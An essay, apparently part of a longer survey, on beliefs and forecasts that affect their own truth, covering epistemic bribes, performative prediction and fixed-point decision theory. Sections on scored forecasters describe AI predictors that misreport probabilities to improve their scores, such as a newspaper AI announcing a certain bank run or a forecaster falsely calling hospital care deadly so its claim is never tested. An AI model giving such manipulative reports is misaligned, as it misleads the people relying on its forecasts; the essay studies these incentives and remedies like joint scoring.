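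They prove that the algorithm gets close to the optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires that the world respond smoothly and that the agent visit every state often enough whatever its policy. The agent must also receive a bonus for acting randomly that is large enough to outweigh the world's response, and the policy it finds is optimal only with the bonus included. A large bonus can change the optimal policy considerably. In the same Newcomb's problem, a bonus of weight 1 would make the optimal agent take one box 99% of the time, but a weight of 5 would reduce this to 73%.

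## What should one believe when believing changes the facts?

A world that responds to an agent's policy can also respond to its beliefs. This makes it less clear what the agent should believe, because a belief is meant to match the facts, and here the facts depend partly on the belief.

In *Epistemic Decision Theory*, Hilary Greaves (2013) starts with *pure observers*, for whom this problem does not arise. A pure observer's credences neither influence the things they are about nor give evidence about them. For example, someone wondering whether it will rain tomorrow is a pure observer of the weather.

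Greaves's two conditions resemble the outward condition and the information condition, but they concern particular propositions instead of the world as a whole. A man whose face shows his every thought can still be a pure observer of the weather. Greaves's conditions are also stricter in one way, because they exclude influence through ordinary actions. If a shopper believes that the shop will run out of toilet paper and so buys up the stock, her belief helps make itself true. She is not a pure observer of the shop's stock, although the separation assumption still holds.

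### How to score a belief

*Epistemic consequentialism* judges beliefs by how well they serve the goal of believing the truth. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) defines it as the view that people should change their beliefs whenever they can do so and know that it would make their beliefs more accurate overall.

To apply this view, we need a measure of accuracy. The *Brier score* of a credence $x$ is $(1-x)^2$ if the proposition is true and $x^2$ if it is false, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For several propositions, we can add up the scores. Suppose that rain has probability $p$ and a forecaster has credence $x$ in it. Her expected score is

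$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=p(1-p)+(x-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $x=p$. If she thinks the probability of rain is 0.3, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 0.5 and 0.30 for saying 0.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if anyone with coherent credences (ones that obey the laws of probability) expects a better score from those credences than from any others. Some natural measures fail this test. If we used the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect a distance of 0.42 for her honest answer and only 0.30 for ruling out rain.

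Philosophers use these scores to explain why beliefs should follow certain rules. Joyce and Weatherson describe a forecaster, Bojan, who has a credence of 0.4 in rain and also 0.4 in no rain. Whether or not it rains, he scores 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With 0.5 in each he would score 0.50, so he can be sure that switching would make him more accurate, even if he learns nothing new. Similar arguments support *conditionalization*, the rule that when you learn something, your new credences should be the ones you previously had conditional on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes several rules of belief that philosophers defend with decision theory in this way.

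The calculation for the forecaster assumed that $p$ stays the same whatever she believes. This is true of a pure observer but not of the people in Greaves's cases.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

In *Promotion*, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers candidates without much confidence. She cannot hide what she thinks, so if her credence that she will get the job is $x$, her chance of getting it is $1-x$. If her credence is 0.2, her chance is 0.8, and once she notices this, 0.2 is clearly too low. Only one half matches the chance it produces. It is also the most accurate credence she can adopt, because her expected Brier score is

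$$(1-x)(1-x)^2+x\cdot x^2=\tfrac14+3\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence matches the chance it produces, but some are more accurate than others. If his credence is $x$, his expected inaccuracy is $x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 if he is half confident and 0 if he is certain either way. Bob has a practical reason to be confident, since he doesn't want to fall, but being certain of failure would be just as accurate. Greaves says she feels pulled in both directions. Half confidence fits Bob's evidence perfectly, yet he knows that if he were certain, he would be right.

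### Beliefs that are only symptoms

Alice's and Bob's credences influence the facts. In two of Greaves's other cases, the credences are evidence about the facts but don't influence them, and evidential and causal versions of epistemic decision theory give different answers. As in decision theory for actions, only the evidential version treats adopting a credence as evidence about things the credence cannot affect.

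*Arrogance* concerns a man who wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks people who are sure of their arrogance are usually humble, and people who are sure of their humility are usually arrogant. If he ends up with credence $x$ that he is arrogant, he takes this as evidence that the probability is $1-x$. But he doesn't think his credence makes him arrogant or humble.

The evidential calculation is the same as Alice's and gives one half. Under the causal version, if his credence starts at 0.2, he treats the probability as 0.2 whichever credence he considers adopting, so he scores best by keeping it. Then he notices that he has a credence of 0.2, which is evidence that the probability is 0.8.

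Greaves therefore considers a *deliberational* version of the causal theory. The agent treats the credence it is leaning towards as evidence, recalculates, and repeats this until it has no reason to change its credence. In Arrogance, this happens only at a credence of one half. This test is similar to ratifiability.

In *Embezzlement*, a woman has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. He predicted how confident she would be of his guilt and may have tampered with files she has since read. If he predicted a credence of $q$, he tampered with probability $q$. The files contain $n$ statements, all true unless he tampered with them, in which case each is as likely to be false as true. Suppose his predictions are always right.

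Under the evidential version, doubting his guilt is evidence that he left the files intact, and if they contain enough statements, this outweighs the error about his guilt. Under the causal version, whether he tampered is already settled, so doubting his guilt would only make her less accurate. The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, but here the causal answer seems clearly right, since she has conclusive evidence that he is guilty.

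### Emily and the imps

Greaves's hardest case is *Imps*. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. In a summerhouse nearby, $n$ other children are reading her mind. If her credence that the child in front of her is there is $q$, each of the others has a $1-q/2$ chance of coming out. So each has an even chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and they will all come out if she is certain that there is no child in front of her.

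Emily should match her credence about each summerhouse child to that child's chance, which leaves an expected score of $(1-q/2)(q/2)$ for each. Her error about the visible child adds $(1-q)^2$. The total is

$$(1-q)^2+n\left(1-\tfrac q2\right)\tfrac q2=\tfrac n4+\left(1-\tfrac n4\right)(1-q)^2.$$

Believing her eyes gives a total inaccuracy of $n/4$, and complete denial gives 1. With fewer than four children in the summerhouse, she does best to believe her eyes. With exactly four, every credence gives the same total. With more than four, lowering $q$ always makes her more accurate overall, so complete denial is best. With ten children, for example, believing her eyes gives a total of 2.5, compared with 1 for denial. Philosophers call this offer of greater overall accuracy in exchange for denying what she sees an "epistemic bribe".

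Switching from evidential to causal reasoning solved the problem for the woman in Embezzlement, but it doesn't help Emily, because her credence really does cause the children to come out. Deliberation doesn't help her either, because she already knows how they will respond.

| Case | Answer that seems rational | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
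| Leap | Disputed | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | ½ | ½ | Whatever he already believes | ½ |
| Embezzlement, more than four statements | Certain of guilt | Certain of innocence | Certain of guilt | Certain of guilt |
| Imps, more than four children | Certain the child is there | Certain no child is there | Certain no child is there | Certain no child is there |

Greaves concludes that none of these theories captures what we ordinarily mean by rational belief. The deliberational theory handles most of the cases, but all three theories allow Emily to be wrong about the child in front of her in order to be more accurate about the children in the summerhouse.

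Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues more generally that treating epistemic value as fundamental leads to implausible trade-offs about what to believe, just as treating good outcomes as fundamental often does in ethics. Joyce and Weatherson reply that a ban on all such trade-offs would go too far. When Bojan raises both his credences to 0.5, he moves one further from the truth. If this were forbidden, he could keep his incoherent credences.

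### Judging a belief and judging its adoption

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019), Konek and Levinstein argue that an accuracy-based theory need not approve of Emily's false belief. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a man around a shop. If the man has butter on his shopping list but picks up margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down that he picked up butter, the mistake is in the notes. Actions are supposed to make the world fit our desires, whereas beliefs are supposed to fit the world.

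Konek and Levinstein therefore judge the act of adopting a belief by its consequences, but judge the belief itself by how well it fits the world as it is. Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse and Emily believes her eyes. Each child then has an even chance of coming out, and she expects a score of 2.5, where lower is better. In that same world, the credences she would have if she took the bribe have an expected score of 1 + 10 × ½ = 6, so she should prefer her own.

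If she takes the bribe, she scores 1. But all the children are then outside, and someone certain of that would score 0. By this standard, she ought to prefer that person's credences to her own, even though adopting them would change the children's behaviour and give her an expected score of 5.

Konek and Levinstein call people irrational if they prefer, or ought to prefer given their evidence, other credences to their own. This makes it irrational for Emily to deny that the child is there. Alice is rational only if her credence is one half, and Bob is rational whatever his credence is. If Emily cares only about accuracy, she may still have a practical reason to take the bribe. Similarly, reading her sister's diary could make her more accurate, but leaving it unread would not make her beliefs irrational.

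Two acts that produce the same belief can also have different consequences. Konek and Levinstein imagine that Emily has two mental switches. Both make her believe that there is no child, but the summerhouse children respond to only one of them. The extra accuracy then depends on which switch she uses, so it is strange to credit it to the belief.

Konek and Levinstein's account needs an extra principle to condemn Emily after she takes the bribe. By then she is certain that no child is in front of her, so she has a perfect accuracy score by her own credences. They say that she should estimate accuracy using the chances she knows, even where her credences differ from them. They admit that this principle gives the wrong answer when someone can become more accurate by misjudging those chances. The case against Emily therefore depends on evidence she has ignored as well as on how accurate her beliefs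 seem to her.

### Counting all of Emily's beliefs

Joyce and Weatherson object to how we have scored Emily. With ten summerhouse children, we counted 11 propositions, but her credences in these also commit her to credences in many others. For example, if she denies that the visible child is there, she must also deny that this child and the first summerhouse child are both outside, even though they are.

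There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outside. If Emily is honest, she divides her credence equally among the 1,024 that include the visible child. Her Brier scores for all the descriptions add up to 1,023/1,024. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a false description and gives no credence to the true one, so her scores add up to 2.

Scoring every proposition that can be built from the original 11 produces the same ranking. Honest Emily averages about 0.25 per proposition, while bribed Emily averages 0.50, the worst possible average for someone with coherent credences. Adding more children doesn't change the ranking, because the total score over complete descriptions is always below 1 for honest Emily and equals 2 for bribed Emily. Joyce and Weatherson prove that honesty also scores better under many other proper scoring rules.

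This gives Emily a reason not to deny the child's existence altogether, but she can still gain by doubting it. Suppose she has credence $q$ in the visible child, matches her other credences to the chances, and treats the children as independent. Her expected total over the 2,048 descriptions is

$$1+\left(1-q+\tfrac{q^2}{2}\right)^{10}(2q^2-4q+1).$$

This is about 0.999 if she believes what she sees and 0.994 if she lowers $q$ to 0.4. The gain is tiny, but it would still give someone who cared only about this score a reason to doubt what she can plainly see.

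Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that their result covers only bribes that require certainty in a maximally specific falsehood. In their own example, a forecaster named Ankita has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, matching their chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition becomes certain to be true. If the two are independent, her expected total inaccuracy over the four possible combinations falls from 0.59 to 0.18, so she still gains a lot of accuracy from a small error when all the combinations are counted.

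They suggest another way to resist such offers. Perhaps people should have credences that *constitute* being accurate now, instead of credences that *cause* them to be accurate. This might exclude the smaller bribes too, but then a distinction much like Konek and Levinstein's would exclude them, and the longer list of propositions would no longer be essential.

### What would Emily have to believe?

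Emily can see the child, so it is not obvious what else she would believe if she became certain that no child was there. Schwarz (2022), in *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, considers two possibilities. She might believe that she isn't having the experience of seeing a child, which would conflict with her experience. Or she might believe that she has taken a drug that makes her hallucinate children. That belief would fit her experience, but she has no evidence that she took such a drug.

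Schwarz compares her with a man in an example from the philosopher David Christensen. The man is at a party and has a device that finds a disagreement between him and an expert on fish and replaces his belief with the expert's. To keep his beliefs consistent, the device may have to remove some true ones, such as an accurate memory of a misprinted picture. Schwarz is inclined to think that the man may use the device, even if a display lists the changes in advance.

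The truth of the man's new beliefs about fish doesn't depend on whether he adopts them, but the truth of Emily's beliefs depends on what she believes. Schwarz doubts that this difference explains why the device seems acceptable and the bribe doesn't. Emily would have to form a false belief about her own experience or about whether she can trust her senses, and gaining many true beliefs about children may not make up for an error that important. If so, judging beliefs against a fixed world, as Konek and Levinstein do, doesn't explain what is wrong with the bribe.

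This explanation fits Imps better than the other cases. Alice and Bob have no misleading experience, and changing their credence would not make either of them wrong about their senses. We still need to know what they should believe, and their cases are difficult only because the facts depend on their beliefs.

### May Bob be unsure?

Carr (2017) argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that someone in Bob's position can reasonably be unsure. In her version, a yoga teacher who is never wrong tells you that your chance of doing a handstand equals your confidence that you will do it. Suppose that before the teacher spoke, your credence in success, conditional on this information, was one half. Conditionalization then requires a credence of one half after you hear it, although you know that certainty either way would be perfectly accurate.

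Carr gives three reasons to think that the evidence allows this. You might have good evidence, perhaps from past experience or a brain scan, that you are the kind of person who stays unsure in such situations. The teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, so a symmetrical credence seems reasonable. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

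She then asks how proper scoring rules could have seemed to support conditionalization in such a case. If we hold the probability of success at one half, being certain of success has an expected Brier score of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for staying unsure. But you know that if you were certain of success, you would succeed and score 0. The 0.5 figure includes situations in which you are certain but fail, and the teacher has told you that these cannot happen.

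Carr calls the calculation that includes these situations *nonconsequentialist* because it ignores the consequences of having the belief. It measures how close a set of credences is to the truth in situations where nobody has those credences. That makes sense for an abstract set of numbers, just as a map can be accurate if nobody owns it, but Carr argues that the result cannot be the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs.

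After Carr's objection, epistemic consequentialists must choose whether to count the effects of beliefs. If they do, they can say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but they must sometimes reject conditionalization. Ignoring the effects lets them keep conditionalization, but they then need another explanation of why anyone should follow it. Carr prefers to ignore the effects and give up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. The arguments that used accuracy to defend conditionalization and coherent credences then need a new foundation.

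Konek and Levinstein think that accuracy can still provide an answer, as long as people achieve it in the right way. They compare two ways to give your partner a present she wants. You could find out what she would like, or you could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill might work more reliably, but we would not usually call it a good way to choose a present. The comparison makes it plausible that how people achieve accuracy matters, but it does not explain why closeness to the truth should matter in situations where nobody has the belief.

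Both kinds of calculation can also give strange results for beliefs about your own mind. Suppose you are equally likely to end up with or without a certain credence. You would be sure to be right if you were certain of whichever credence you turned out to have. Yet staying unsure does better on the nonconsequentialist calculation, with an expected score of 0.25 against 0.5 for certainty, where lower is better. On the consequentialist calculation, certainty about your own credences always does better, even though psychologists might give you good evidence that you sometimes misjudge them.

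Carr hopes that a better theory could explain why we should believe what our evidence supports. *You should believe and desire what would be best* (Roth, 2026) gives an example that complicates this rule too. Suppose all the evidence shows that your friend Artie is a murderer, but you can tell that you don't believe it. You then have excellent evidence for the claim "Artie is a murderer, and I don't believe it". This claim is true, but it would become false if you believed it.

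Roth concludes that you should believe what it would be *best* to believe, taking into account what would be true if you believed it. To avoid Emily's bribe, he adds that causing *other* good beliefs does not make a belief better. Emily's belief then gets no credit for bringing out the summerhouse children, but the effect of Bob's belief on his own jump still counts. Roth thinks Bob is permitted to believe either that he will succeed or that he will fail. But if we apply the same rule to credences and measure their accuracy with the Brier score, Bob must be certain one way or the other, which is the conclusion Carr rejects.

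Roth also uses the murder case against the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks that people should accept some epistemic bribes. Pettigrew says we are reluctant to accept them because we have a useful habit of judging beliefs by the evidence, which misleads us in unusual cases. Roth objects that this habit would make it seem fine to believe both that Artie is the murderer and that you don't believe he is, but believing both seems terrible.

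Nobody in this debate disputes that Alice should have a credence of one half. Apart from Pettigrew, they mostly agree that Emily should believe what she sees, but they disagree about why. A more basic disagreement remains over Bob, who can be certain of becoming more accurate without any new evidence, and whether that gives him a reason to change his mind.

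## Is there always a belief that stays true once it is held?

Exactly one of Alice's possible credences matches the chance it produces, while all of Bob's do. In other cases no credence matches. Social scientists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they asked whether a published forecast can be correct if people react to it.

### Forecasts that people react to

An election forecast can change the vote. Some voters may join the side they expect to win (a *bandwagon* effect), and others may rally to the expected loser (an *underdog* effect). If the forecaster corrects for the reaction, people will react to the corrected forecast too. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices and other social events, showed that some public forecast will still come true if the forecaster knows how people will react and the reaction has no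 jumps.

Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote after a published forecast of 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the result. A forecast of 52% produces 52.4%, but a forecast of 52.5% produces exactly 52.5%. If each further point instead subtracts 0.2 points, the correct forecast is about 51.7%. The general argument is that an unbroken line plotting the result against every forecast from 0% to 100% must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result.

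A correct forecast may exist even though repeatedly correcting the forecast fails to find it. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, so that next year's price will be $20 minus 1.5 times the published forecast. A forecast of $8 comes true, but a forecaster who starts at $9 and then always publishes the latest price as the next forecast will see prices of $6.50, $10.25 and $4.63, each further from $8 than the one before.

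There may be no correct forecast if the result jumps as the forecast changes. For example, the candidate might get 52% of the vote after any forecast of 50% or less, but only 48% after a higher one, because some supporters think the race is won and stay at home. Every forecast of the candidate's share would then be wrong.

### Stable models and best models

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem under the name *performative prediction*, from a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. Let $\theta$ be a predictive model, $D(\theta)$ the data that the world produces once the model is in use, and $\ell(z,\theta)$ the model's error on a data point $z$. There are two things one might look for:

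$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}E_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell(z,\theta)],\qquad \theta_{\text{best}}=\arg\min_{\theta}E_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z,\theta)].$$

As with policies, a stable model does best on the data it produces, while the best model has the lowest error once we count its effect on the data. But predictions, unlike policies, can be true or false.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) illustrates the difference with loans. In a simple version, a model predicts that a fraction $\tfrac12+\theta$ of one group of borrowers and $\tfrac12-\theta$ of a second, equally large group will repay. The prediction affects repayment, perhaps because trusted borrowers get better terms, so the true fractions are $\tfrac12\pm(0.1+0.3\theta)$. The stable model predicts 64% and 36%, which is correct. The model with the lowest average squared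 error predicts 75% and 25%, when the true fractions are 67.5% and 32.5%. Its predictions are wrong for both groups, but they widen the gap between the groups' repayment rates, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict.

Companies usually want the model with the lowest error, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), but researchers often look for a stable model instead. They do this because a stable model is easier to find and certify, and because the main methods only involve retraining. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes the tools for finding stable models as relatively mature, even when nothing is known about how the world responds. Methods for finding the model with the lowest error are still scarce.

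When people's response to a prediction jumps, there may be no single stable model, but a random mixture of models can still be stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because people often act when a prediction passes a threshold, and gives an example that has a best model but no stable one.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a model predicts 90% for these patients, they get the care and only 20% die. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 20%, so they no longer get the care and 90% die. Suppose the model instead predicts 70% for five out of every seven patients, chosen at random, and 71% for the other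 two. Overall, 70% of them die, and no single prediction would have done noticeably better against those outcomes. This mixture is therefore very nearly stable, but its predictions are 20 points too low for the first group and 51 points too high for the second.

The *best* single prediction in this example is exactly 70%, the closest the model can get to the truth without triggering the care that would save most of the patients.

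### What a scored forecaster reports

The hospital's problem comes partly from the threshold, but scoring can reward a wrong forecast even if the world responds smoothly. Most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption outright in a 1956 paper.

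Suppose that reporting a probability $p$ makes the event's chance $0.3+0.3p$. The only report that comes true is $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.429. The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

$$(0.3+0.3p)(1-p)^2+(0.7-0.3p)p^2=0.3-0.3p+0.4p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p=0.375$. The event's true chance is then 0.4125, so the forecaster does best by publishing a number that it knows to be 3.75 points too low. The error adds about 0.0014 to the expected score. But the low report also moves the event's chance further from one half, which makes the event easier to predict and takes off about 0.0026.

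This is what normally happens. Write $c(p)$ for the event's chance after report $p$, and $c'(p)$ for how fast the chance changes with the report. At a report that comes true, the slope of the expected Brier score is

$$c'(p)\,(1-2p).$$

A report strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best one only if the report has no effect on the event at that point or is exactly one half. Otherwise, a small change to the report in one direction improves the score.

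In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules and any number of outcomes. If the world's response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both best-scoring and a fixed point.

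The best-scoring report can also be very far from any fixed point. The table gives the best report under the Brier score for the examples so far and for two response functions that Oesterheld and colleagues use.

| Event, and its chance after report $p$ | Reports that come true | Best-scoring report | True chance after that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example: $0.3+0.3p$ | 0.429 | 0.375 | 0.4125 |
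| Death in hospital: 0.9 up to the threshold of 0.7, then 0.2 | None | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Bank run: $p-1.5(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$ | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.946 |
| An event that nearly copies the forecast: $0.024+0.97p$ up to $p=0.8$, then 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.024 |

In the bank example, a newspaper's AI could truthfully announce a 10% chance of a run. But it scores better by announcing that a run is certain, because almost everyone then withdraws their money and the announcement is nearly right.

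For the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the true chance is at most the steepness of the response times the report's distance from one half. If a forecaster has little influence, its best report is therefore close to the true chance. To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. In the 948 cases where the calculation finished in time, the distance between the best report's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10, out of a maximum of about 1.41. These were toy worlds, so the figure is weak evidence of how much influence real forecasters have.

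With two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the error as small as we like, as long as we know a limit on how steeply the world responds. But these rules have to make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a small error near two thirds, but only a few cents for the same error near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

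Changing what the forecaster optimises works better. Suppose it takes the event's chance as given, reports that chance, sees how the world responds, and repeats. Starting from 0.375 in the simple example, its reports would be 0.4125, 0.424, 0.427 and so on, approaching 0.429. It never chooses a report for its effect on the event. Under suitable conditions this process leads to a fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also come close to one if each trader is small. If there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 0.6 end up at 0.1, and those that start above it end up at 0.9.

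### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach is to ask for a forecast of what would happen under each possible response. The hospital could ask for one probability of death with extra care and one without, and then choose whether to give it. Neither forecast would then affect its own truth.

But the forecaster could still affect the choice. An honest forecaster predicts a 20% death rate with care and 90% without, so the hospital gives the care. Deaths are harder to predict with care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16. If it instead falsely claims that care would raise the death rate above 90%, the hospital withholds the care, so the claim is never tested and the forecaster expects a better score of 0.09.

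Hudson's solution is to score two or more forecasters against each other. With two, each forecaster's reward is its own score on the chosen option minus the other's score on it. If the patients become easier to predict, they become easier for both forecasters, so neither gains from steering the hospital.

The hospital also needs a suitable rule for making its choice, such as using the more favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster falsely claims that care is deadly, the hospital acts on the other's honest 20%, and the liar loses points. If one falsely claims that patients do well without care, the hospital may withhold care, but then the honest forecaster wins. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report), the hospital picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest.

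The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so any disagreement comes from dishonesty, not ignorance. Hudson found that training models on such a contest in a toy environment made them more accurate and led to better decisions. The training could also remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. The method suits a hospital better than a bank run, where thousands of depositors respond separately and none has agreed to follow a decision rule.

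### A sentence about your own credence

A belief can also affect the facts without anyone publishing it. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when your credence in it is below one half. Its graph is the one that jumps over the diagonal, so no credence matches the facts. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) gives a realistic version, in which Alice's boss will promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below one half, and otherwise won't.

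The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that someone who cares about accuracy may have to be incoherent in such a case. Campbell-Moore works through the argument with the Brier score. Let $x$ be your credence in the sentence and $y$ your credence in its negation, and add up the two scores:

$$(1-x)^2+y^2\ \text{ if } x<\tfrac12,\qquad x^2+(1-y)^2\ \text{ if } x\ge\tfrac12.$$

The lowest possible total inaccuracy is 0.25, and you can reach it only with $x=\tfrac12$ and $y=1$. These credences add up to 1.5, but credences in a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. The best coherent credences are one half in each, which give a total inaccuracy of 0.5, twice as much as the incoherent ones.

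Campbell-Moore replies that the rule behind this argument, which is to have whichever credences would turn out most accurate if you had them, leads to much stranger results than incoherence:

- Someone should have a credence of one half in the sentence and 0 in "the sentence is true or 0 = 1", although the two are obviously equivalent.
- If a sentence is true exactly when your credence in it is *at most* one half, the rule tells you to have a credence of exactly one half. The sentence is then a true description of your own mind, and you are only half sure of it.
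- If we allow credences below 0, a sentence can require one. A sentence that is true exactly when your credence in it is between −¼ and ½ gets a credence of −¼.
- The answer can depend on how we measure inaccuracy. For one more complicated sentence, the Brier score requires credences of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation, while the plain distance from the truth requires 0.5 and 0.

The second result is especially awkward for Caie, who had also defended incoherence by arguing that coherent people cannot always be right about their own credences. Incoherent people who follow this rule cannot always be right about theirs either.

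In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie does not treat such results as a decisive refutation of the theory. A simple ethical theory that gives sensible answers in most cases may sometimes surprise us and still be right, and Caie thinks the same could be true here. Caie objects instead that in a great many cases the theory cannot separate rational credences from irrational ones. People often lack the concepts to consider all the ways their credences might affect their accuracy, so they have no expected accuracy to compare.

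Campbell-Moore prefers to judge credences against the world as it is, as Konek and Levinstein do. This removes the reward for incoherence, but it leaves no credence you can settle on. If your credence is one third, the sentence is true, so you ought to prefer a credence of 1. Once you adopt 1, the sentence is false, so you ought to prefer 0.

One solution is to stop requiring every sentence to have a single probability. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) develops a logic in which some self-referential sentences have only a range of probabilities. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgment.

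Another way is to smooth out the jump. Suppose the sentence depends on what a brain scanner reads, and the reading may be off by up to 0.01 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. As the credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the chance that the sentence is true falls steadily from 1 to 0. At a credence of one half, the chance is also one half, so that credence is stable.

The scanner may be perfect while you know your own credences only approximately. The sentence is then definitely true or definitely false, but you can't tell which if you can't tell whether your credence is just above or just below one half. A credence of one half is reasonable given what you know. Real minds plausibly have this limit, since hardly anyone could tell a credence of 0.499 from one of 0.501.

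Smoothing alone does not answer Caie's argument. With the imperfect scanner, you could have a credence of 0.51 in the sentence and 1 in its negation. The sentence would certainly be false, and your total score would be about 0.26 (lower is better), much better than the 0.5 for a credence of one half in each. We need both repairs, because smoothing provides a credence that matches the facts, and judging credences against the world as it is removes the reward for moving away from that credence.

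### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

In other cases, more than one belief would stay true once held. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a page on the rationality forum LessWrong, gives the example of believing "I'm confident", which can make a person confident, while believing the opposite can make them unconfident. An agent can't choose between two such beliefs on accuracy alone, because either would be true if held.

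*Fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, lets the agent's goals decide. Abram Demski, who also co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, set it out in 2023. In ordinary decision theory, an agent starts with a set of credences. In FixDT it starts with a rule $b$ that maps each set of credences $p$ to the credences that would be correct if the agent held $p$. For a pure observer, $b$ gives the same answer whatever $p$ is. The agent then has to meet two requirements. It must settle on a fixed point of $b$, so that its credences are correct by its own lights, and among the fixed points it must pick the one with the highest expected utility:

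$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\,:\,b(p)=p}E_p[U].$$

If $b$ has no jumps, there is at least one fixed point to choose. Alice has no choice in her original case, since the only credence allowed is 1/2. Bob may choose any credence, and since he doesn't want to fall, he should be certain that he'll get across.

FixDT can also do without a separate list of actions. Suppose an engineer connects a robot's motor directly to the robot's credence $x$ that the motor will turn, so that the motor turns with probability

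$$3x^2-2x^3.$$

A credence of 0.6 makes the motor turn 64.8% of the time, and a credence of 0.4 makes it turn 35.2% of the time. The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. If turning the motor would take the robot to its charger, which gives it 10 units of utility, the fixed points have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The robot therefore settles on being certain that the motor will turn, which makes it turn. If turning would knock over a vase, the robot settles on being certain that the motor won't turn. In both cases the robot only chooses what to believe, and its "actions" are the parts of the world that respond to its credences.

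### Why some fixed points are hard to learn

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how its motor responds. A robot that could learn this for itself would be more useful, but the theory has difficulty with this because the robot observes only whether the motor turned, never a probability. It can give more weight to hypotheses that would have moved its credence towards what happened, but a hypothesis may be wrong in a way that the robot's observations never reveal.

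Suppose the robot is considering two hypotheses. The true one is the formula above. The false one is that the motor turns with probability $x/2$, whose only fixed point is 0. The robot averages the two according to their weights. If the false hypothesis has more than 20% of the weight, the average's only fixed point is also 0. The robot therefore has to believe that the motor won't turn, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither loses any weight, and the robot never discovers that it can move.

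If the false hypothesis starts with only 10% of the weight, the robot can settle on a credence of about 0.94. The motor then turns about 99% of the time, much more often than the false hypothesis predicts, and the robot soon learns to control the motor.

The robot has a further difficulty with fixed points that *repel* nearby credences. With the original wiring, a credence of 0.9 makes the motor turn 97.2% of the time. The evidence pushes the credence up towards 1, so 1 is an *attracting* fixed point. A credence of 0.51 makes the motor turn 51.5% of the time, so the evidence pushes the credence away from ½. A hypothesis that correctly identifies ½ as a fixed point will tend to lose weight whenever the robot is close to ½ but not exactly there. (The $8 wheat price repels forecasts in a similar way.)

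Being unable to stay at ½ does the robot no harm, since it would rather have the motor definitely on or definitely off. But an engineer could wire the motor so that, when the robot's credence that it will turn is $x$, the chance of it turning is $x+2x(1-x)(\tfrac12-x)$. The fixed points are still 0, ½ and 1, but now ½ attracts and the other two repel. At a credence of 0.9, the motor turns only 82.8% of the time, so the robot judges itself overconfident and lowers its credence. If it keeps following the evidence, its credence approaches ½ and the motor turns about half the time, although complete certainty would have given it full control.

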